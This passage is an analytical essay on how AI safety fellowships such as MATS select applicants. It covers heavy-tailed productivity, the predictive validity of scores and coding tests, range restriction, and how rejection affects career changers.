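| Well-cited authors of papers in *Nature*, by citations | 3.1 | 16 | 400 |
| Scientists with long careers, by total citations | 3.1 | 7.5 | 25 |
| Scientists with long careers, by papers written | 2.1 | 3.8 | 8.5 |
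| Workers in jobs such as cook, by output | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

These numbers come from curves fitted to the data, so the last column is partly extrapolation. According to the review, the top 1% of workers in jobs like cooking produce 3.7% of all output, but its own measure of how much these workers' output varies implies about half that. Output in ordinary jobs is therefore spread even more evenly than the review suggests.

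AI safety research is probably closest to the third row, where a scientist at the top 1% threshold gets 7.5 times as many citations as the median scientist. That is well above the reply's figure of 3 and far below its figure of 1,000. The real spread among newcomers may be wider, because the data cover only scientists who kept publishing for decades.

Citations probably exaggerate how much better the best work is. Readers of Daniel and Todd's review objected that researchers tend to cite the paper everyone else cites, even if the next best is nearly as good. Similarly, a bestselling novelist may be only slightly better than a rival but get most of the sales. One reader asked whether a funder should pay 1,000 times as much for a researcher who gets 1,000 times the citations, when a slightly weaker person would have done almost equally good work that the best researchers could have built on.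 Daniel and Todd agreed that differences in talent needn't explain differences in outcomes.

Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis (2026), in *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*, examine the same ambiguity in groups that include American biology and computer science faculty competing for federal grants. They write that heavy-tailed success is common in competition, but it's unclear when it comes from skill that has had a fair chance to accumulate and when it comes from early winners going on to take most of the prizes.

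It is more useful to know how many times better the best people are than whether performance is "heavy-tailed". A commenter on *How much does performance differ between people* pointed out that a log-normal distribution, the standard example of a heavy-tailed one, is practically indistinguishable from an ordinary bell curve when its variance is low. Human height, for example, may be log-normal even though nobody is ten times as tall as anyone else.

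### How far selectors could know in advance

A selector can only act on differences that are visible beforehand. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a summary of the review, uses a lottery as an example. The winnings are extremely unequal, but every ticket has the same chance of winning, so there is no reason to pay more for one ticket than another. If luck produces most of the differences in how research careers turn out, a fellowship gains little by being selective.

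The best evidence against the lottery view is a 2016 study of physicists by Sinatra and colleagues, on which Daniel and Todd rely heavily. It covers 2,887 scientists with long publishing careers. In its model, the citations a paper receives are the product of the scientist's fixed ability factor and luck, which is drawn afresh for each paper. Luck dominates for any single paper but mostly averages out over a career, and the data don't fit a model in which all scientists are equally able. The ability factor varies much less than total citations, which also depend on luck and on how many papers someone writes. A scientist at the top 1% threshold has about 2.9 times the median ability, and one at the top 0.01% threshold has about 5.5 times.

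So ability in this sense is real and lasting, and it differs fairly widely between people, but estimating it takes a long record. Daniel and Todd say it can be estimated for scientists about 15 years into their careers, and their example uses a scientist's first 20 or 50 papers. Fellowship applicants usually have few papers or none, and the model implies that one well-cited paper is mostly luck.

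Scores in mathematics competitions provide an earlier signal. Among contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students marked out of 42, each extra point is associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.5% more citations later in life. If the effect compounds, 20 extra points predict about 2.4 times as many citations. That is a striking difference for a school-age test to predict, but it is again much closer to a factor of three than to a factor of 1,000.

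Suppose output is log-normal and someone at the top 1% threshold for output produces *R* times as much as the median person. If selection scores correlate at *r* with the logarithm of output, an applicant at the top 1% threshold for scores should on average produce *R* to the power *r* times as much as an applicant with a median score.

| True gap (*R*) | Expected gap if *r* = 0.3 | Expected gap if *r* = 0.5 | Expected gap if *r* = 1 |
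|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 7.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 32 | 1,000 |

With the spread found among scientists and a fairly good test (*r* = 0.5), a top-scoring applicant is worth about 2.7 median ones. That would justify a good deal of selection, but a mentor who could supervise three median applicants in the time the top scorer needs should take those three instead. A thousandfold gap would justify heavy selection even with a poor test, which is why defenders of selectivity care so much about the tail of the distribution.

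Selectors may also judge extreme cases better than middling ones. A reader of the review mentioned a Canadian programme that rates inventions for a small fee. Many inventors with bad ratings go ahead anyway, which avoids the usual problem of seeing outcomes only for those selected. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, compared with none of those with the lowest. Another reader noted that the raters could pick out roughly the top 2%, but that their ratings hardly distinguished among the rest of the top 20%. Inventions aren't people, but a fellowship with the same pattern would identify a few exceptional applicants and choose almost at random among the next group.

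Daniel and Todd finished their review a little less confident that large predictable differences are widespread. They still guessed that such differences are common in complex work whose results can spread widely. They also thought it often reasonable to act as if the differences exist, partly because even a modest chance of a very heavy tail raises the expected value of the top candidates. In his summary, Todd goes further and suggests that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could multiply someone's expected output several times. The difference in citations is smaller, with a scientist at the 90th percentile having about one and a half times as many as one at the 80th.

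### The best candidate and the last one admitted

The top candidate is hard to replace when ability is heavy-tailed. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) reports a simulation of applicant pools of different sizes. As the pool grew, the gap between the best and second-best applicant shrank if ability followed a bell curve, but widened if ability was log-normal with a wide enough spread, because a bigger pool was more likely to contain an exceptional applicant. In the log-normal case, an employer with hundreds of applicants could reasonably be dismayed when the top candidate turns down the job.

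Employers do report gaps of this kind. In a survey discussed in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* (2025), leaders of effective altruist organisations put the median difference between their first and second choice at $50,000 for junior posts and $225,000 for senior ones. One participant in the discussion added that even a slightly worse hire might take up more than 60 hours of colleagues' time a year, which would count as supervision in the worked example. Others were sceptical. The survey apparently had only seven respondents. One commenter calculated that, taken literally, the answers imply that a first choice working about two-thirds of the time is as valuable as a second choice working full time, and doubted that this is true of most jobs. The employers had also seen their first choices at work but had to imagine how their second choices would have done.

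A fellowship with 120 places faces a different decision from an employer with one. In the log-normal simulation, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the first two, and it would normally be smaller still around the 120th place. Errors in assessing people shrink these gaps further. So a heavy tail gives a programme good reason to make sure of its top few candidates, but not to spend long deciding who gets the last place. Whether to create a 121st place depends instead on what the mentor's hours would otherwise produce.

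### Why the best work may count most

In *AI research is a max-performance domain*, Jason Wei, an AI researcher, argues that a career in the field depends on the researcher's best five works and hardly at all on their average. A researcher can have dozens of failed projects in a year and still succeed by producing something seminal every few years. They can also be bad at everything other than the research itself. Wei has known outstanding researchers who present terribly, and one who probably wouldn't pass a basic coding interview. By contrast, a pianist or a football defender can't succeed with a serious weakness.

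This means that a few people and projects matter enormously, which supports selectivity but also counts against the way most programmes select. Wei thinks interviews are especially useless for AI research because they penalise mistakes heavily and don't reveal exceptional strengths. Suppose an exceptional specialist has a 60% chance of passing each of three tests in subjects they will never need. If the results are independent and the programme requires all three passes, it will reject the specialist 78% of the time.

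Wei's advice assumes that failure has very little downside. That may be roughly true for a company training models. In safety research, a mistaken result could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe, so the expected value calculation should count failures too.

### When weak work does harm

Some defenders of selectivity think weak work is worse than a waste of mentoring and money, because it changes what a whole field believes. In *The median researcher problem*, John Wentworth claims that roughly median researchers, rather than the best ones, mostly determine which ideas spread in a field. If most people in a discipline don't understand statistics, for example, badly analysed results will circulate even though the most competent researchers can see the errors.

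On this view, admitting many weaker people could do harm even if the best researchers carry on as before. If a field of 1,000 researchers adds 500 newcomers who are all weaker than anyone already in it, the new median researcher is someone who used to be at the 25th percentile.

Several of Wentworth's readers objected that influence is concentrated in a small minority, such as the heads of laboratories. One reader had met a researcher who knew that the work in their field stood on shaky foundations but went along because that was how things were done, which suggests bad incentives more than a lack of ability. Another pointed out that median engineers copy the best engineers because anyone can see whether a machine works.

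That last objection also suggests that Wentworth's worry applies more to theoretical alignment, and to arguments about how future systems will behave, than to engineering. When a safety technique either stops an attack or doesn't, weak work is fairly easy to spot. In the other two areas, judging the work takes much of the skill needed to do it, so weak work is harder to spot and the case for caution about the number of people is stronger.

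In May 2023, MATS responded to critics who thought the field was growing too fast. It took seriously the worry that newcomers would simply defer to their mentors. It required each fellow to write a plan one month in, explaining what danger their research addressed and how the project would help, and it housed fellows from different research groups together so that they would argue. It also kept its grants well below what its typical fellow could earn in an industry internship, to discourage people who mainly wanted a career in AI.

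Training programmes risk producing people who then make AI more powerful. MATS, judging its own programme, roughly estimated that one additional typical fellow working on safety would offset the harm from five to ten additional typical researchers working on capabilities. At the lower figure, a cohort would do net harm only if more than five fellows went into capabilities for each one who went into safety. One reason MATS gave for its estimate was that most capabilities researchers did pointless things like image generation. The ratio would be much less favourable for a talented fellow who joined the team training a leading company's next model.

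### Sparing people a long mistake

Defenders also argue that frank advice is kinder. Their strongest example is the former researcher who wished they had given up on AI safety earlier. It can take people a long time to find out by trying whether they are suited to the work. One participant in the same discussion had heard from researchers that it's hard to judge less than six months of research, and that one or two years is more realistic. The participant thought some people would struggle for so long that a research career makes no sense for them, particularly if they have good alternatives.

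Another commenter distinguished people who are excited by the work from people who do it out of a vague sense of obligation. The first group may improve, and may enjoy the work even if they don't. The commenter worried more about the second group, because existential dread was pushing these people into careers that didn't suit them. Frank advice would help the second group most, and an adviser could start by asking why they want the job.

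The marginal-value rule gives less support to blunt verdicts than people sometimes assume. The mentor in the worked example rejects D because the mentor has too few hours. It would be honest to tell D that the programme had no room, but a mistake to tell D to leave the field, because a shortage of mentoring time is no reason to discourage D from spending evenings on AI safety.

### Low bars, odd candidates and more training

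The rule can lead to very different acceptance rates in different programmes. An online course costs almost nothing per extra student if the material already exists, so it should admit nearly anyone who might benefit. A fellowship that gives each person several hours a week with a senior researcher should be much more selective.

Heavy tails are also a reason to attract more applicants. In the 80,000 Hours simulation, when a minority of people are much better than the rest, the 1,000th applicant can be almost as useful to the employer as the 100th. The article concludes that organisations should search widely and that people should apply for competitive jobs they don't expect to get. Anyone who believes the best researchers are worth hundreds of ordinary ones should be especially worried about a message that puts off even one of the best.

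An unconventional candidate can have a higher expected value than a conventional one despite a high chance of failure. One participant in the 2022 discussion doubted that the field had properly tested what happens when outstanding psychologists, philosophers or people who study animal behaviour think seriously about alignment. The first few might make easy discoveries that the hundredth machine-learning graduate would miss. They might also need more supervision, which a selector would have to weigh against the possible gain.

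The value of extra money to the field can change too. A reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expected a great deal of new funding for AI safety soon, partly from donors who had become rich through Anthropic. If money becomes plentiful, the field will run short of good people and projects to fund, and training produces both. In the worked example, candidate E becomes worth admitting once there is no better use for the stipend, provided that mentors have time.

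Training can also increase the supply of mentoring. Suppose a mentor spends three hours a week for a year on someone who then supervises others for five hours a week over the next four years. The mentor spends about 150 hours and the field gets back about 1,000, so on average the training adds more mentoring time than it uses if it has more than a 15% chance of working. A selector who looks only at what candidates will produce during the programme would miss this, and might prefer a gifted researcher who will work alone to a slightly weaker one who will go on to teach. But the hours come back over several years, so they are worth less to anyone who expects the most important decisions about AI to come before then.

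## How well applications predict good research

Selection is worthwhile only if selectors can tell in advance who will do good work. The most detailed public evidence about an AI safety fellowship is *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a website of 31 statistical analyses covering five MATS cohorts. It is dated 10 May 2026 and names no author, and MATS doesn't seem to have published its own version. Whoever wrote it had application records, mentors' ratings and lists of alumni publications, and wanted to improve selection for autumn 2026. Its admission figures are consistent with the acceptance rate of about 4–7% that MATS quotes to applicants.

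The site has some mistakes. The number of applicants for experimental research who reached the third stage is 638 on one page and 791 on another, and some sample sizes also differ between pages. Patterns that recur in several cohorts are therefore more trustworthy than any single figure.

### Who got through in summer 2026

Summer 2026 was the tenth cohort. MATS made offers to 126 of its 2,203 applicants.

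| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached stage three | 804 | 36.5% |
| Drew interest from a mentor group (a test, interview or ranking) | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

In stage one, a language model screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. In stage two, a language model scored the remaining applications against written criteria. In stage three, applicants chose mentor groups, and each group ranked the people it wanted. The stage-two score removed most of the applicants who were cut, including most of the 1,187 who dropped out at that stage. Mentors then passed over another 615.

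About three-quarters of applicants chose the "empirical" track, which covers experimental research. Research skills made up 50% of their score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. The formula also cut the research mark by 15% if the applicant's experience was in an adjacent field and by 40% if it was in a distant one. An outstanding researcher from a distant field could therefore lose 0.8 points on a four-point scale, more than the average gap of about 0.7 points between people who reached stage three and people whom the score kept out. Mentors may have good reasons to want relevant experience, since a fellow has only a few months to produce something. But the criterion is narrow, and it counts most heavily against the unconventional candidates whom some people on both sides of the argument want more of.

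*Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* tests the score using AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The score's AUC for predicting which people mentors would rank was 0.82 across all empirical applicants and 0.68 among those who reached stage three.

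The higher figure is partly circular because most people with low scores never reached a mentor, so no mentor could rank them. The lower figure is fairer, and it means that the score and the mentors' rankings put a pair of applicants in the same order about two times in three. That agreement would be less impressive if mentors could see the score, and it's unclear whether they could. The score and the mentors can also both be wrong about an applicant, so a better test is how fellows did once they arrived.

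### A coding test that predicted admission but not ratings

The summer 2026 fellows had no ratings yet when the site appeared, so the evidence on performance comes from earlier cohorts. Applicants to cohorts 7, 8 and 9 took the same commercial programming test from CodeSignal. Mentors later rated each fellow's skill in their field, execution of research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the test scores with admission and with the average of the four ratings.

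| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows in the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

People who got in had clearly better coding scores than people who didn't, but among those who got in, the better coders didn't get better ratings. Each of the three correlations between coding score and rating is very uncertain because the groups are small. Pooling them gives roughly −0.09, plus or minus about 0.14, so a strong positive correlation among fellows is very unlikely.

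The author calls this a paradox and recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight. MATS still gives some applicants to its winter 2027 cohort a three-to-five-hour coding assessment, though it may be a different test. Selection makes the correlation among fellows differ from the correlation among applicants, and the author's advice assumes they are the same.

### How selection can hide a real correlation

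Range restriction is the distortion that comes from seeing only the people who were selected. It arises here partly because fellows differ less than applicants do. If nearly everyone admitted can program well, programming skill can't explain much of the difference between the best fellow and the worst, even if bad programmers would have failed.

The other effect comes from letting one strength make up for another. Suppose good research depends equally on coding and judgement, each marked out of 10, and a programme admits anyone whose marks add up to at least 16. An applicant with 10 for coding and 6 for judgement would just get in, as would one with 6 for coding and 10 for judgement. Mentors would rate these two fellows equally because both have 16 in total. Among fellows who only just got in, coding scores would therefore have no correlation with ratings, even though an extra mark for coding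 would improve any applicant's research as much as an extra mark for judgement.

A more realistic version suggests how large the effect could be at MATS. Suppose a programme admits the top 5.7% of applicants by overall impression, and this impression has a correlation of 0.5 with both coding scores (an AUC between 0.70 and 0.78 suggests roughly 0.4 to 0.5) and later performance. If all three are normally distributed, a coding test that has a correlation of 0.25 with performance among all applicants will have a correlation of only about 0.05 among fellows. A test with a correlation of 0.21 among applicants will appear to have none among fellows.

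In this example, 0.25 is also the correlation at which reviewers give the test the right weight. So MATS should expect a near-zero correlation among fellows if its reviewers used the test well. The sample of 198 fellows is far too small to distinguish a correlation of 0.05 from zero. A clearly negative correlation would suggest that reviewers had relied on the test too much. The correlation is negative in two of the three cohorts, but neither result is large enough to be conclusive.

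Some evidence suggests that MATS traded strengths against each other. Fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for commitment to the aims of AI safety, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14 in the three cohorts. In two of the cohorts, they also tended to get lower ratings for knowledge of AI safety. Mentors would produce this pattern if they took excellent programmers who cared less about safety, but took weaker programmers only if they cared a great deal. Good programmers may also be less committed on average among all applicants, and nothing on the site rules that out.

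The coding result suggests that, among people who have reached the standard of a MATS fellow, scoring a few points higher on the test does little to predict a mentor's rating. The test could therefore still be useful for choosing among 2,000 applicants.

### What the rest of the application adds

*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* describes another attempt to predict ratings, using the whole application. The features included the coding score, the applicant's education and counts of the skills in their CV. For cohorts 8 and 9 they also included reviewers' marks for independence in research, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety.

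Together the features explained 8% of the variation in ratings in cohort 7, 34% in cohort 8 and 26% in cohort 9. The author writes that the figure was under 25% in every cohort, but it was higher in cohorts 8 and 9 according to the table of results. An application that explained 25% of the variation would have a correlation of 0.5 with ratings.

These percentages are probably too high, because the author tested each model on the same 55 to 67 fellows used to fit it. The models appear to use five features for cohort 7 and nine for each of the other two, and even random features in those numbers would explain about 9%, 14% and 17% of the variation on average. A standard correction for this lowers the results to roughly zero, 23% and 12%. So the commentary's "under 25%" may be about right, though the author doesn't give this reason.

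Reviewers' marks seem to have been the most useful part. In *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, the four marks explained 16% of the variation in cohort 8 and 18% in cohort 9. Counts of skills a language model found in CVs explained only 5% and 6%. The author points out that the comparison is unfair to automated scoring, because MATS's later scoring system did much more than count skills. But it suggests a person reading an application can notice something a list of skills leaves out.

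Data on references make mentors' choices harder to trust. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who didn't, according to *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. Applicants with a referee from academic AI research were also ranked more often than those without one, 11.3% against 7.1%. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that in the previous cohort, the 32 fellows with a referee at a safety organisation were rated slightly higher than the rest, by 0.33 points out of ten, while the 40 with a referee from academic AI were rated 0.49 points lower. Offsetting strengths could again explain this, and the groups are small. Once the model included the reviewers' marks, adding whether someone had a referee at a safety organisation did not improve its predictions.

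MATS also compared its score with an external test. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran one of the mentor groups in summer 2026 and gave applicants a five-hour research-engineering exercise that they had designed independently. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that, among the 87 applicants who completed the exercise, results had a correlation of 0.05 with MATS scores and 0.15 with coding-test scores. Both figures are compatible with zero and with a modest positive correlation. Everyone who took the exercise had already passed several selection stages, which weakens the observed correlations here too. The exercise also measured engineering, which is only part of research.

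*Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* examines a different sort of test, which asked applicants to judge a fictional research direction. Mentors ranked 47% of applicants whose answers exceeded expectations and 12% of those whose answers fell below them. The test, with an AUC of 0.63, predicted rankings about as well as the application score did in the same group. The two hardly correlated, so each probably measures something the other doesn't. However, MATS flagged 24 people for cheating with AI, and on average they scored as well as the top group. Written tests taken at home may become less predictive as AI systems get better at them.

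### Whether ratings measure good research

All the results about performance so far use mentors' ratings, so they are only as reliable as those ratings. Each mentor marked four separate qualities, but *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall impression accounted for 60–69% of the variation in these marks. Someone who impressed a mentor with their research also tended to get high marks for commitment and knowledge. Psychologists call this a halo effect, though the marks may also agree partly because people who are good at one of these things are good at the others.

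Reviewers graded a research plan written by each fellow, and their grades agreed little with the mentors' ratings. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* gives correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts. The grades also had almost no correlation with whether the fellow later published anything. If two judgements of the same people in the same few months agree so little, at least one is a poor measure of how good their research is, perhaps because planning research is a different skill from doing it.

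Noisy ratings make every predictor look worse than it is. Suppose the true quality of fellows' work has a correlation of 0.7 with mentors' ratings and 0.5 with an application score. If the errors are unrelated, the score will have a correlation of only 0.35 with the ratings and will explain 12% of their variation instead of 25%. No selector could predict all of the remaining variation in quality either, because a fellow may get an unsuitable project or a mentor who has little time.

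Publications are a more objective outcome, although they reward speed and are weak evidence of whether the work made AI safer. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that application features distinguished fellows who later published from those who didn't, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78. A strong publication record was the best single predictor in the later cohorts. These results are encouraging, but the paper's smallest cohort had only 21 fellows, and it again tested each model on the fellows used to fit it. Many fellows in the most recent cohort had also had only about six months to publish.

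*Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that mentors' average rating of MATS fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten from cohort 6 to cohort 9. The share of fellows who averaged 8 or more was 22%, 33%, 25% and 40% in those four cohorts. Completed applications rose from 878 for cohort 7 to 1,296 for cohort 9. The paper finds no clear improvement and suggests that the quality of the applicants probably matters more than the selection method. Another explanation may be that mentors compare fellows with others they have seen recently, so a better cohort would get similar ratings. Cohorts also grew, which would have lowered the average if MATS had to accept lower-ranked applicants.

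### Results from ordinary jobs and medical research

Psychologists have spent decades measuring how well employers' tests predict performance at work, with far larger samples than MATS has. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary reported high correlations with job performance for several methods and became a standard reference. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that the usual corrections for range restriction had made many of these correlations too high, typically by 0.10 to 0.20.

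Earlier reviewers took a large correction for range restriction from one kind of study and mistakenly applied it to another as well. In the first kind, researchers test applicants and follow up the ones who are hired, so range restriction can be severe. But in about 80% of studies, researchers test people who already have the job. Their employers almost never chose them by the test in question, so their scores are usually about as spread out as applicants' scores would be.

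In a follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett and colleagues set the old and new correlations with job performance side by side:

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
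| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

In a structured interview, the employer asks every candidate the same prepared questions and scores the answers against a set standard. An unstructured interview is closer to an ordinary conversation, and it predicts job performance less than half as well. Most of the best methods test people on something close to the job. A later estimate for general mental ability is lower still, at 0.23, though some psychologists think the revision corrects too little.

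These are averages, and the same method can work much better in one place than in another. The average correlation for structured interviews is 0.42, but Sackett and colleagues expect it to be below 0.18 in about 10% of settings. Employers can also combine methods, and the average correlation across combinations of one to five common methods was 0.47.

Range restriction still matters for MATS. Reviewers probably looked at the coding scores when choosing fellows, so MATS is more like the minority of studies in which a large correction is appropriate. The revised estimates are also corrected for unreliable ratings, and the MATS figures aren't. A raw correlation near zero among fellows is therefore compatible with the test working about as well as tests do elsewhere.

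These results are also hard to apply to fellowships. Sackett and colleagues note that work samples and job knowledge tests don't suit jobs that people learn after they are hired. Many fellows learn the work after they are selected, and a test of interpretability methods would favour applicants who already knew them over people who could learn them in a month. And research takes longer to judge than most of the jobs in these studies, where a supervisor could see fairly soon who was doing well.

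Medical schools that train researchers face a problem closer to that of MATS. In the United States, MD-PhD programmes train people as both doctors and scientists, hoping that most will have careers in research. In *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues used national data on 4,659 alumni and more detailed records of 593 graduates from two universities. They tested whether university grades, admission test scores, the time between university and the programme, and some personal characteristics such as age predicted how long people took to finish, what kind of institution they later worked in, and how much of their time they spent on research.

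None of these measures predicted any of the outcomes, alone or together. This held when Brass and colleagues compared only the top fifth of applicants on these measures with the bottom fifth. The samples are dozens of times larger than those at MATS, so chance is a much less likely explanation.

Range restriction is still a plausible explanation. Everyone in the national data had won a place on a very selective programme, so even those with the lowest marks were probably strong students, and some may have got in because the rest of their application was outstanding. The outcomes also leave out a lot, such as whether someone who spent 80% of their time on research for 30 years discovered anything important. The result is a good reason for an MD-PhD programme not to worry about small differences in marks between candidates it would be happy to take, but it is much weaker evidence about what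 would happen if the programme started admitting people with bad marks.

### How many of the best applicants get in

Critics argue that even a good selector can reject many capable people, and we can use MATS's acceptance rate to roughly estimate how many. Suppose ability, meaning the quality of the research someone would do, is normally distributed and has a correlation of 0.5 with the selection score, close to what Sackett and colleagues found for combinations of methods. Suppose also that the programme admits the 5.7% of applicants with the highest scores.

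1. In a normal distribution, 5.7% of people are more than 1.58 standard deviations above the mean. That is the score an applicant needs.
2. People above this cut-off have an average score 2.0 standard deviations above the mean.
3. With a correlation of 0.5, people's ability is on average half as far above the mean as their score. So those admitted are on average 1.0 standard deviation above the pool in ability.
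4. The same reasoning works in reverse for the truly best 5.7%. Their ability averages 2.0, so their scores average only 1.0, well short of the cut-off.
5. Scores vary around what ability would predict, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.87. Someone with an ability of 2.0 must beat their expected score by 0.58, which is 0.67 of these standard deviations. They have a 25% chance of doing so. Averaging over everyone in the best 5.7% gives 26%.

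With a correlation of 0.3, the cut-off stays at 1.58. Those admitted average 0.3 × 2.0, or 0.6, standard deviations above the pool's average. A typical member of the best group now has an expected score of only 0.6 and must score 0.98 higher than that to be admitted, so about 15% of the group get in. The table shows both cases and a more optimistic one for a programme with 126 places and 2,203 applicants.

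| Correlation of score with ability | Average ability of those admitted | Share of the best 126 admitted | Number of the best 126 rejected | Share of those admitted who are below the pool's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.6 | 15% | 107 | 27% |
| 0.5 | +1.0 | 26% | 93 | 13% |
| 0.7 | +1.4 | 40% | 75 | 3% |

A lottery would admit about seven of the best 126 applicants. With a correlation of 0.5, the programme admits about 33, and its typical fellow is better than 84% of applicants. Defenders of selectivity can point to this as a large benefit from some tests and reading time. But the programme also rejects the other 93, who are better than most of the fellows it admits, as its critics suspect.

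Exceptional applicants are more likely to get in than the rest of the best group, but the programme could still easily miss them. About three of 2,203 applicants would be at least three standard deviations above the mean. An applicant at exactly that level has a 46% chance of getting in if the correlation is 0.5, and a 77% chance if it is 0.7. If output has a heavier tail, the programme loses more good work when it misses these people, but it doesn't miss more of them, provided that abler people always produce more.

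The example treats ability as one quantity, which in one way makes selection look harder than it is. Mentors at MATS wanted different skills. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* found that groups studying the insides of neural networks put a lot of weight on mathematics, while groups working on how to control and oversee AI systems preferred software engineering and soft skills. An applicant who would be mediocre in one group could be excellent in another, so a process that matches people well could do better than the table suggests. Requiring everyone to pass a single score before meeting any mentor loses some of that advantage.

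The programme would still reject most of the 93 even if it improved its tests considerably. At a correlation of 0.7, which would be remarkably high for personnel psychology, it would reject about 75 of its best 126 applicants. Accepting more people would also reduce that number, but whether the extra places are worthwhile depends on the marginal value of the mentors' time.

### People whom the score would have rejected

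In summer 2026, MATS let some people into stage three by routes other than the stage-two score. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* follows them to see whether mentors wanted people whom that score alone would have kept out.

A language model had recommended 118 of them to particular mentor groups, and mentors ranked 13 (11%), compared with 19% of all empirical applicants in stage three. The extra applicants were less likely to succeed, as expected from their scores, but selecting on the score alone would have excluded 13 people whom a mentor was willing to take.

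Another 14 got through because their coding scores were in the top 10%. Mentors ranked five of them, or 36%. The author compares them with the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the usual way, none of whom mentors ranked, and concludes that the coding route clearly added value. This comparison is too generous, because the 14 coders had an average application score of 2.55, slightly above the stage-three average of 2.46, whereas the low scorers averaged 0.06. A fairer comparison is with stage three as a whole, where mentors ranked 19%, and that difference could easily be luck. Still, this result doesn't suggest that MATS should have turned the coders away.

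Fourteen people who failed stage two had already trained with one of the mentors, and eight of them were still ranked. Most of these rankings probably came through that mentor's own selection process, which ran alongside the main one. The mentor had seen them work, which is better evidence than an application, but may also have favoured people they already knew.

None of these people had mentor ratings when the author wrote, so we don't know whether they did good research. We know even less about the other 892 empirical applicants rejected at stage two. Mentors ranked none of them, but hardly any mentors had the chance to, and only 11 of the applicants were invited to a test or interview.

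Some rejected applicants apply again. About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants, according to *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Some had probably improved, and some had probably learned to fill in the form better. People who had come close to being selected may also have been more likely to return. The figures don't separate these explanations, but they show that an earlier rejection is poor evidence that someone has no chance.

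In the worked example with a correlation of 0.5, the best 126 applicants each have, on average, a 26% chance of being selected in one round. Applying in two rounds would raise this to at most 45%, or less if the same weakness in their application counts against them both times.

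## Whether high bars and blunt messages drive capable people away

Applying twice helps only people who are still willing to apply. Some capable people never apply because they assume they would fail, and some give up on AI safety after a rejection. Others would keep trying but can't afford months of unpaid preparation, can't move to London or Berkeley, or know nobody who could explain how hiring works. Critics of the filters tend to group all these people together, though they need different kinds of help. Better wording in an advert might encourage someone who underrates themselves to apply, but it wouldn't help someone who can't afford the preparation.

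### Accounts from career changers

The fullest accounts come from interviews in the same study that reported 670 applications for a single job. The 25 interviewees were 18 experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety and seven people who worked on the hiring side. Thirteen people, with an average of 15 years' experience, called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs. Nine candidates didn't know which signals employers were looking for, and one described "gates and keys and locks that you don't understand".

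Seven of the 18 had reached a point where carrying on felt unsustainable. The interviewers gave two reasons why people drop out: money, and not knowing whether it is worth trying. Only the second has much to do with what people hear from the field. Leaders of organisations that exist to bring people in had told some that they should consider another direction. A reader of the study with more than 20 years in public health had heard a very discouraging message from several people, who said that former government employees as a group are too rigid and rule-bound for AI work.

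Seven out of 18 can't be read as a dropout rate, because most of the professionals came forward after the same interviewers published an article about problems with hiring, so people with bad experiences were probably more likely to take part. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had found work from those still looking. People who gave up after one rejection probably weren't reading articles about AI safety hiring, so the interviews would tend to miss them.

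Marais (2026), in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, gives a month-by-month account of a freelance web designer's attempt to enter the field. Marais became worried about AI in late 2025, took two career-advice calls and then redesigned web pages for two AI safety organisations without pay. After six months of treating paid work "like a side project", Marais had promising leads but no contract. Several advisers had recommended writing in public to show commitment, but Marais thought this was a poor use of time for someone who wants to work in operations. Ben West, a hiring manager who replied, also doubted the advice and would rather see people succeed at the work they want to be hired to do.

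One reader drew a different conclusion from the same story, suggesting that if the field were desperate for generalists, people wouldn't have to work unpaid to get in, so perhaps it needs only very skilled ones. Another, with more than 20 years in communications, wondered whether there was a shortage. On that view, Marais was one of many people competing for a few jobs, and kinder messages would only have increased the competition.

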